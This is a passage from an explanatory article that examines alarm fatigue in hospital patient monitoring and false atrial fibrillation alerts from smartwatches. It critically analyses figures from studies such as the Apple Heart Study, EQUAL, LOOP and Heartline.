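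The programme recorded missed events, which makes it more informative than most. Emergency teams attended 3,243 patients, 979 of whom had a change in heart rate or rhythm in the hour before. The technicians detected the problem and correctly notified staff in 772 of these cases (79%), but not in the other 207. The share later rose to 84%. The clinic gives no comparable figure for when nurses monitored patients on their own, so it's unclear whether central monitoring misses fewer events.

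The technicians warned the emergency team directly about 105 patients. Twenty-seven of these patients later had an arrest, and the team resuscitated 25 of them, or 93%. The clinic compares this with a national survival rate of about 24%. That comparison is too favourable, because resuscitated patients can still die before leaving hospital, and the team had advance warning.

The total number of arrests also can't show whether it was safe to stop monitoring the low-risk patients. A monitor mainly helps staff discover an arrest sooner, so a better test would be how long unmonitored patients waited for help after an arrest and how many survived.

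### Limits, delays and electrodes

Changing the alarm limits can remove far more alarms than changing who is monitored. *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications in a paediatric hospital* (Pater et al., 2020) reported a 69% fall in notifications, from 71 to 22 per monitored bed-day. That figure alone doesn't show whether staff missed more or fewer emergencies.

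The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia made a smaller reduction, from 27.4 to 21.6 notifications per occupied bed-day, according to AHRQ's *Pediatric Patient Safety Learning Laboratory to Reengineer Continuous Physiologic Monitoring Systems*. AHRQ is the American government agency that funded the work. The starting points may be closer than they look, because some occupied beds may not have had a monitor. If 40% of patients were monitored, 27.4 notifications per occupied bed-day would be about 69 per monitored bed-day.

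The Philadelphia team changed the standard limits and sent alarm messages to nurses' smartphones. Response to alarms improved by 59%. The phones may explain much of the improvement, since the text messages in the 2015 study had given only the room number and the word "monitor". AHRQ gives no count of missed emergencies, but the team developed a way to test for them by staging simulated alarms for dangerously low blood oxygen on working wards and measuring whether nurses responded. Real emergencies are too rare for a quick test.

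Delaying alarms removes the brief ones. A monitor with a 15-second delay stays silent if a child's oxygen level drops below the limit for eight seconds, but if the level stays low, the alarm sounds 15 seconds late. In 2026, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reported that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A slightly longer delay than 30 seconds would have removed nearly all of these short alarms, but it would also have hidden repeated short drops, which may be an early sign of trouble in a newborn. A monitor could count the drops and sound an alarm if there were too many.

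*Utilizing Data and Alarm Champions to Enhance Alarm Management* (Mullen, Sattari and colleagues, 2024) describes several changes that Texas Children's Hospital made over ten years. The hospital lowered the oxygen alarm limit from 93% to 90%, lengthened the alarm delay and replaced three-lead ECGs with five-lead ones to prevent alarms for failed leads. It also trained nurses as "alarm champions" to suggest limits for individual patients. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Reducing Alarms on a Pediatric Unit* (2024), alarms fell from 178 to 97 per bed per day. The new oxygen limit cut oxygen alarms by only 10%, while the longer delay and the five-lead ECGs together cut total alarms by 28.5%.

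Staff reported no significant adverse effects from the new limit and none from the longer delay, which they tried on several patients before using it for everyone. A trial that small could easily miss a rare harm. Even if 30 patients had no problems, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 10%.

Philips (2026), which makes monitors, summarises a study with better safety data. Yang and colleagues (2025) used conditional rules to decide when an alarm should sound. The typical number of alarms per patient-day fell by 75% in a children's intensive care unit and by 82% in a cardiac unit, and a 74% reduction persisted after two years. Staff did not have to escalate patients' care more often. That is reassuring, though this measure would not reveal an emergency that staff treated successfully but late.

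Applying wider limits to every patient is risky. Koomen and colleagues note that wider limits make a monitor less sensitive to changes in a patient's condition, and that the safe range for a critically ill patient shifts as the illness does. Tailoring the limits to each patient avoids this risk but takes time, knowledge and permission. In the 2015 Philadelphia study, nurses needed a doctor's order to change the limits. In a survey that Lewandowska and colleagues describe, between 3% and 40% of nurses had never heard of or used 27 basic functions of their monitors.

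HealthExec's *Boston Medical Center innovation reduces alarm fatigue* reports that Boston Medical Center widened its standard heart-rate limits and required nurses to respond to the remaining heart-rate alarms, by upgrading "warnings", which had not required a response, to "crisis" alarms. This is sensible, because staff who are allowed to ignore some alarms get used to ignoring them.

Fresh electrodes are cheap but have a narrower effect. American critical-care nursing guidelines recommend preparing the skin and changing ECG electrodes daily. Lewandowska and colleagues report that a hospital that followed the guidelines had 30% fewer alarms, but it made other changes at the same time. Poor signals caused few of the false rhythm alarms at UCSF, so fresh electrodes should mainly reduce technical alarms.

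Nurses can also respond faster without a new limit or filter. The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center gave emergencies such as cardiac arrest distinct sounds and reduced the number of alarms that nurses received, and response times fell by 15% to 59%. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports that response times fell by 15% to 23% after nurses received a simple reminder of good practice, with no such improvement in the comparison group.

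### The CalmWave pilot

Software can also help tailor alarm limits. CalmWave combines monitor data with medical records to recommend limits for each patient, and staff decide whether to apply them. Wellstar, an American hospital group, began using it in one cardiac intensive care unit in December 2024. Catalyst by Wellstar's *CalmWave’s pilot demonstrates 58% reduction in non-actionable ICU alarms* reports 58% fewer alarms that required no action, but this is the group's own figure, and Wellstar had invested in CalmWave.

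The 58% comes from an earlier test on stored data. In the first six weeks of live use, bedside alarms fell 47%, from 1,635 to 873 a day. According to the report, technical alarms also fell by more than half, which cut interruptions from 68 to 36 an hour. But 1,635 and 873 alarms a day work out to 68 and 36 an hour, so the hourly figures appear to repeat the 47% drop in all bedside alarms.

The pilot had no comparison group, and the report doesn't give the number of patients. A few empty beds, or the departure of one patient with hundreds of alarms a day, could explain part of the fall in alarms. Wellstar says that nurses who followed the recommendations learned of deterioration "up to 15 minutes earlier", but it doesn't give an average, the number of cases, or a count of missed or delayed emergencies. The pilot would have been much more useful to other hospitals if Wellstar had reported alarms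 per patient-day and reviewed every emergency for alarms that the new limits had delayed or prevented.

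## What false alerts cost outside hospital

In hospital, a nurse can check an alarm within minutes. When a watch reports an irregular pulse at home, the wearer has to decide what to do, and finding out whether the alert was right can take weeks.

### From the wrist to a diagnosis

Suppose a 68-year-old woman feels well, but her watch notifies her of possible AF after several irregular readings. So far, the alert's only effect is to worry her.

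She then records a 30-second ECG on the watch, but it may not settle whether she has AF. If it shows a normal rhythm, the AF could have ended before she started recording. If the result is inconclusive, she will probably try again several times. If the result is AF, the software may be wrong.

Next she sends the trace to her doctor. Someone at the clinic has to spend time opening it, reading it, replying and filing it. The American Medical Association (2026) surveyed physicians in six countries and found that only 3% never review data from wearables. It names missing workflows and a lack of trust in the data as the main barriers to using the data. If reading such traces is nobody's job at the clinic, a doctor has to do it between appointments.

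The clinic may then order a longer recording, usually with a chest patch. An insurer or health service pays for most of this, although an American patient may pay part of the bill. If the patch finds AF, the doctor will consider anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. If it finds nothing, the patient could still have AF, which comes and goes, and another notification a month later could start the process again. A false alert can therefore take more work to resolve than a true one, which a single clear trace can confirm.

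### Two figures from the Apple Heart Study

The Apple Heart Study, which Apple sponsored and Stanford researchers ran, was the largest early test of watch notifications. It began in November 2017, according to DAIC (2019), a cardiology trade magazine. The study, which had no clinics of its own, enrolled people through an app. Those who received a notification had a video consultation and then got an ECG patch by post.

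Of 419,297 participants, 2,161 (0.52%) received a notification over a median of 117 days. *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches* puts the rate at 3.2% among those aged 65 or over. It reports rates of 1% overall and 3.6% in the older group for Fitbit's study. At a rate of 3.2%, 32,000 of every million older wearers would receive a notification in about four months.

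The study's two best-known results are that a later patch found AF in 34% of people, and that 84% of notifications were right when a patch was already recording. Because of the delay before the patch arrived, the 34% is compatible with very different rates of false notifications. If 84% of the 450 people with usable patches really had AF when first notified, that would be 378 people. The patches found AF in 153, so 60% of the true cases would have had no AF during the recording. If only half of the original notifications were right, that share would be 32%.

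The 84% may be too high for first notifications. Participants received a patch only after their first notification, so anyone notified while wearing one had been notified at least twice. People with repeated notifications probably have AF more often than people with a single one.

The 34% figure would be more useful to a doctor deciding whether to order a patch, because it predicts what the patch will show, while the 84% figure would be more useful to an engineer improving the algorithm. Neither figure covers most of the people who received a notification, since only about one in five returned a patch with usable data.

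*Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* also reports that 71% of the single one-minute pulse readings that the software judged irregular were correct. Requiring five irregular readings out of six raised this share only to 84%, so many of the false readings probably came one after another from the same people.

### The EQUAL trial

The Apple Heart Study had no comparison group, and its participants were 41 years old on average. EQUAL, a Dutch trial, tested watches in older people at higher risk of stroke. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (Van Steijn, Blommestijn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 437 patients aged 65 or over at two hospital centres between November 2022 and December 2023. Their median age was 75, and 46.7% were women. All had a raised score on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which estimates stroke risk from age, sex and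 conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

The researchers randomly assigned 219 patients to six months with an Apple Watch and 218 to standard care. TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients* reports that patients wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and recorded an ECG when they had symptoms or received an irregular-pulse notification. Two trained cardiac nurses reviewed each ECG within 24 hours and discussed any suspected arrhythmia with a cardiologist. If the cardiologist confirmed the arrhythmia, the team phoned the patient.

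Doctors diagnosed AF in 21 patients in the watch group (9.6%) and five in the standard-care group (2.3%). The difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.7) amounts to one additional diagnosis for about every 14 people given a watch. Twelve of the 21 had no symptoms, while all five patients diagnosed under standard care had them. This is good evidence that a watch backed by a review team finds AF that standard care misses.

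The watch's software labelled at least one ECG as AF in 37 people. Twenty had AF and 17 did not, a PPV of 54%. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 69%. This PPV is per person and for ECG labels rather than pulse notifications, so it doesn't contradict the 84% from the Apple Heart Study. Someone with ten false AF labels and one correct one would count as a single true positive, so the share of individual AF labels that were correct could be quite different.

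The 17 people with false labels were 8.6% of the 198 in the watch group who had no AF diagnosis. AF is rarer in younger people, so false labels would make up a larger share of all AF labels. Suppose 0.5% of wearers have AF that the watch could find within six months. If the software detected 95% of those cases and mislabelled 8.6% of everyone else, only about 5% of the people with an AF label would have AF. Younger people have fewer extra beats and would probably record fewer ECGs, but even with a quarter as many false labels, that figure would be just 18%.

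Smartwatches are most common among the people least likely to have AF. Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* (2026) found that 44% of American adults under 50 own one, compared with 24% of those aged 65 or over.

### Reading 4,600 tracings

The patients with watches submitted a median of 21 ECGs each. If the mean was also 21, the 219 patients submitted about 4,600 ECGs, or roughly 219 for each of their 21 diagnoses. The standard-care group had five diagnoses without these ECGs, so each of the 16 additional diagnoses took about 290. The true total is probably higher, because a few people who record an ECG every day would raise the mean but not the median.

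At one minute per tracing, the nurses would have spent about 77 hours reading them, or nearly five hours for each additional diagnosis. At three minutes per tracing, each additional diagnosis would have taken over 14 hours. That workload seems manageable for a trial with 219 watches. A clinic with 10,000 such patients would receive about 1,150 tracings a day, including weekends, and would need several full-time staff to review them within 24 hours. The filters that clinics use for implanted monitors could reduce this load, at the risk of missing some true AF.

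The watches did not replace other tests either. In the watch group, 27.4% of patients (about 60 people) had standard rhythm monitoring, compared with 22.9% (about 50) in the standard-care group. Fewer patients in the watch group visited an emergency department, 5.9% compared with 8.3%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the watches led many worried patients to go to hospital. However, EQUAL's patients could get an answer from a nurse within a day, and most people who buy a watch can't.

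The Bob Vlake Foundation funded the trial. Apple lent the watches and gave travel grants to two of the researchers. It has also worked with American cardiologists on an online guide to handling data from its watches, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026).

### Worry and extra care

*False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* reports on older stroke survivors who wore a watch for two weeks in the Pulsewatch trial. Those who received false AF alerts rated their physical health lower and were less confident about managing their symptoms, and the effect grew with the number of alerts. Some of the false alerts came from noise, and others came from extra beats or sinus arrhythmia, a harmless variation in the normal rhythm.

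The false alerts weren't assigned at random, so they may not have caused the lower ratings, although the researchers say they did. People with frequent extra beats may have had worse health to begin with, which would explain both the alerts and the lower ratings. Sicker people could also have had more alerts, so the link between the number of alerts and the ratings doesn't rule this out. Stroke survivors have an unusually strong reason to fear AF, so the effect may be smaller in other wearers. When the researchers ran a newer classifier on the stored data, it gave fewer false alerts than the statistical method used in the trial.

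*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* reports how anxious people said they felt after an irregular-heartbeat notification. The Michigan study behind it gave participants an Apple Watch and a home blood-pressure monitor, and invited them to call if either device reported an irregular heartbeat. Of 2,615 people who enrolled in the relevant period, 97 called. The researchers analysed 86 of them and reached 76 for an assessment. Of those 76, 32 (42%) felt anxious about the notification, 26 mildly and six moderately. The average score on an adapted anxiety questionnaire was too low to suggest an anxiety disorder.

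Only five of the 86 had AF. But 71 of the alerts came from the blood-pressure monitor alone and one from the watch alone, so the study is much better evidence of how people react to an alert than of how often watches are wrong. It also counted only people who called, so it would have missed those who dismissed the notification. Including them would probably lower the share who felt anxious.

Wearing a watch doesn't seem to raise anxiety in everyone. *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients* found no difference in anxiety or mental health between patients who had owned a smart device before the study and those who hadn't. That is mildly reassuring for doctors who want to offer watches to inexperienced users, but the comparison doesn't test the effect of a false alert.

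Evidence on extra visits and treatment is weaker still. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* followed 16,320 people with known AF for 90 days, matching those who used wearables with similar people who did not. The wearable users received more health care, particularly ablations, which destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the arrhythmia, but their pulse rates were no better controlled. This doesn't settle whether the extra care was necessary, because ablation aims to prevent AF episodes and relieve symptoms, which an average pulse rate doesn't measure. People who buy wearables might also have asked for more treatment without them. Everyone in the study already had AF, so it can't show how much care false alerts cause in healthy people.

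False alerts should rarely lead to anticoagulants if doctors require a clear ECG before prescribing them. More people may receive unneeded treatment after correct alerts. In EQUAL, every patient with confirmed AF started anticoagulants, and an episode needed to last only 30 seconds to count. The drugs may prevent strokes in some of those patients, but others may have AF so brief and rare that the bleeding risk outweighs the benefit. An alert for such AF is like a hospital alarm for a short, harmless run of VT, but it may lead to lifelong drug treatment.

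### What wearers expect and what doctors trust

In EQUAL, an AF label was right for only about half of the people who received one, even though this was a high-risk group. A wearer who hears that a watch is "98% accurate" could easily expect an alert to be right 98% of the time. *Too Much Trust?* (Karow, 2026) calls this mismatch between belief and performance an "accuracy perception gap". Misplaced trust can also do harm when the watch gives no alert, because someone with palpitations who sees a normal result may put off calling a doctor.

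The American Medical Association found that many doctors do not trust data from wearables enough to act on them. If a patient trusts an alert and the doctor doesn't, they may well settle the matter with another test. T. Jared Bunch, a cardiologist at the University of Utah, told TCTMD that inaccurate readings from smart devices are not uncommon and that clinicians have to weigh the anxiety they cause. He still considers wearables extremely valuable for people over 65 with conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes.

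### Medical features and wellness features

One watch can contain features that a regulator has reviewed and others that it hasn't. In the US, this depends mainly on what the maker says a feature is for. Software that looks for signs of a disease, such as AF, is a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise it before sale. A feature that only supports a healthy lifestyle, such as a heart-rate display for exercise, can count as a "general wellness" product if it poses little risk.

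The maker of a new type of medical feature has to show that the feature is reasonably safe and effective for its stated purpose. The first AF features on the Apple Watch went through this process in 2018. The FDA's conditions for such software include clinical tests of its accuracy and evidence that ordinary users can understand the results. Makers of later products can usually get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

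A wellness feature can go on sale without FDA review or accuracy data, although consumer law still forbids deceptive claims. In January 2026, the FDA clarified that many consumer wearables fall into this group, including non-invasive ones that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose, according to Healthcare Brew's *Doctors want wearable data*. Two watches could therefore offer the same kind of reading even if the FDA had reviewed the feature on only one of them, and a buyer would have to read the small print to find out which.

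A cleared feature can miss most cases. The Apple Watch's cleared feature for high blood pressure correctly flagged 41% of people with undiagnosed hypertension and missed the rest. It can still be useful if its few alerts are mostly right and wearers understand that they may have hypertension even if they get no alert.

To clear a feature, regulators check whether it detects what its maker says it does. They don't require a trial showing that people live longer or have fewer strokes. Doctors also want to know whether detection helps the patient, and most physicians in the American Medical Association's survey named randomised trials as the evidence most likely to increase their confidence in consumer wearables.

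### Does finding more AF prevent strokes?

Four large trials have tested AF screening in older people, but none used watches. In Sweden's STROKESTOP, researchers invited half of the 75- and 76-year-olds in two regions to record short ECGs at home for two weeks. About half of those invited took part. After nearly seven years, 31.9% of the invited group had died or had a stroke, another serious clot or a major bleed, compared with 33.0% of those not invited. The difference, about one fewer person affected for every 90 invited, was barely statistically significant.

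The other three trials found more AF but no clear fall in strokes. Each pair of figures gives the screened group first:

| Trial | Screening method | AF found | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | Implanted monitor | 31.8% and 12.2% | 4.5% and 5.6% |
| GUARD-AF | Chest patch for two weeks | 5.0% and 3.3% | 0.7% and 0.6% |
| AMALFI | Chest patch for two weeks, sent by post | 6.8% and 5.4% | 2.7% and 2.5% |

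The Danish LOOP trial followed 6,004 people for more than five years and counted both strokes and clots that blocked arteries outside the brain. Its result is compatible with anything from a 39% reduction in the risk of these events to a 5% increase. Major bleeding occurred in 4.3% of the screened group and 3.5% of the control group, a difference that could also be due to chance. Screening found nearly three times as much AF, so its modest effect on strokes suggests that many of the additional episodes were too short to be dangerous.

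GUARD-AF and AMALFI had less chance of showing a benefit. GUARD-AF planned to enrol 52,000 Americans but stopped at about 12,000 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) reports that screening increased anticoagulant use but not hospital stays for bleeding. It also reports that the researchers advise against routine screening until it is clear whom to screen, how and for how long. In AMALFI, a British trial of 5,040 people, the screened group spent on average only two weeks longer on anticoagulants over two and a half years, a difference too small to have much effect on the number of strokes.

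Arithmetic shows why such trials struggle. EQUAL's difference of 7.3 percentage points means 73 extra diagnoses per 1,000 people screened. If these 73 people had a 2% yearly risk of stroke without treatment and anticoagulants halved it, screening would prevent 0.73 strokes a year per 1,000 people. If the drugs also caused one extra major bleed a year for every 100 people who took them, there would be 0.73 more major bleeds. Most patients would accept that exchange because a stroke usually does more lasting damage, but the harm would outweigh the benefit if their AF carried a lower risk of stroke.

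Under the same assumptions, if 2% of unscreened people had a stroke within two years, screening would reduce this to about 1.85%. A trial would need roughly 140,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. EQUAL, with one stroke in the watch group and none in the other, was far too small to detect or rule out such a difference.

The advice to doctors reflects this uncertainty. The European guideline recommends screening people aged 75 or over, and those aged 65 or over with another risk factor, but Michiel Winter, EQUAL's senior investigator, told TCTMD that it doesn't explain how. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that people aged 65 to 74 may have the best balance between fewer strokes and more bleeding, and favours targeting them over broad screening from 75. Watches' notification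 rule tends to miss short episodes, so the AF they find may be more worth treating than the AF found by implanted monitors.

### Heartline

Heartline is the trial best placed to test watches on this question. It enrolled 34,244 Americans aged 65 or over and assigned three people to use an Apple Watch and a health app for every one without a watch, to measure the effect on diagnosis, treatment and outcomes. Apple and Johnson & Johnson took part in the research.

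TCTMD expected the Heartline results at the American College of Cardiology's meeting in late March 2026. The blog post *ACC 2026 what to watch* (bishnusubedi, 2026) lists 27 late-breaking trials for that meeting, and Heartline is not among them. The American Heart Association's *#ScientificSessions26 Late-Breaking Science announced* (2026) does not include it in the late-breaking programme for November either. As of early December 2026, the outcome results do not appear to have been published.

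*The Heartline Experience* (2025) reports how well people kept to the programme. Of those enrolled, 94% started it. After a year, 93% were using the app at least weekly, and after two years 86% were. These figures are impressive for a trial without clinic visits, so the trial's results, when they come, should not suffer from the poor participation that weakened STROKESTOP. But the app rewarded people with points and reminded them to see a doctor after a notification. Ordinary watch owners get much less help, so even a clear benefit in Heartline might not carry over to them.
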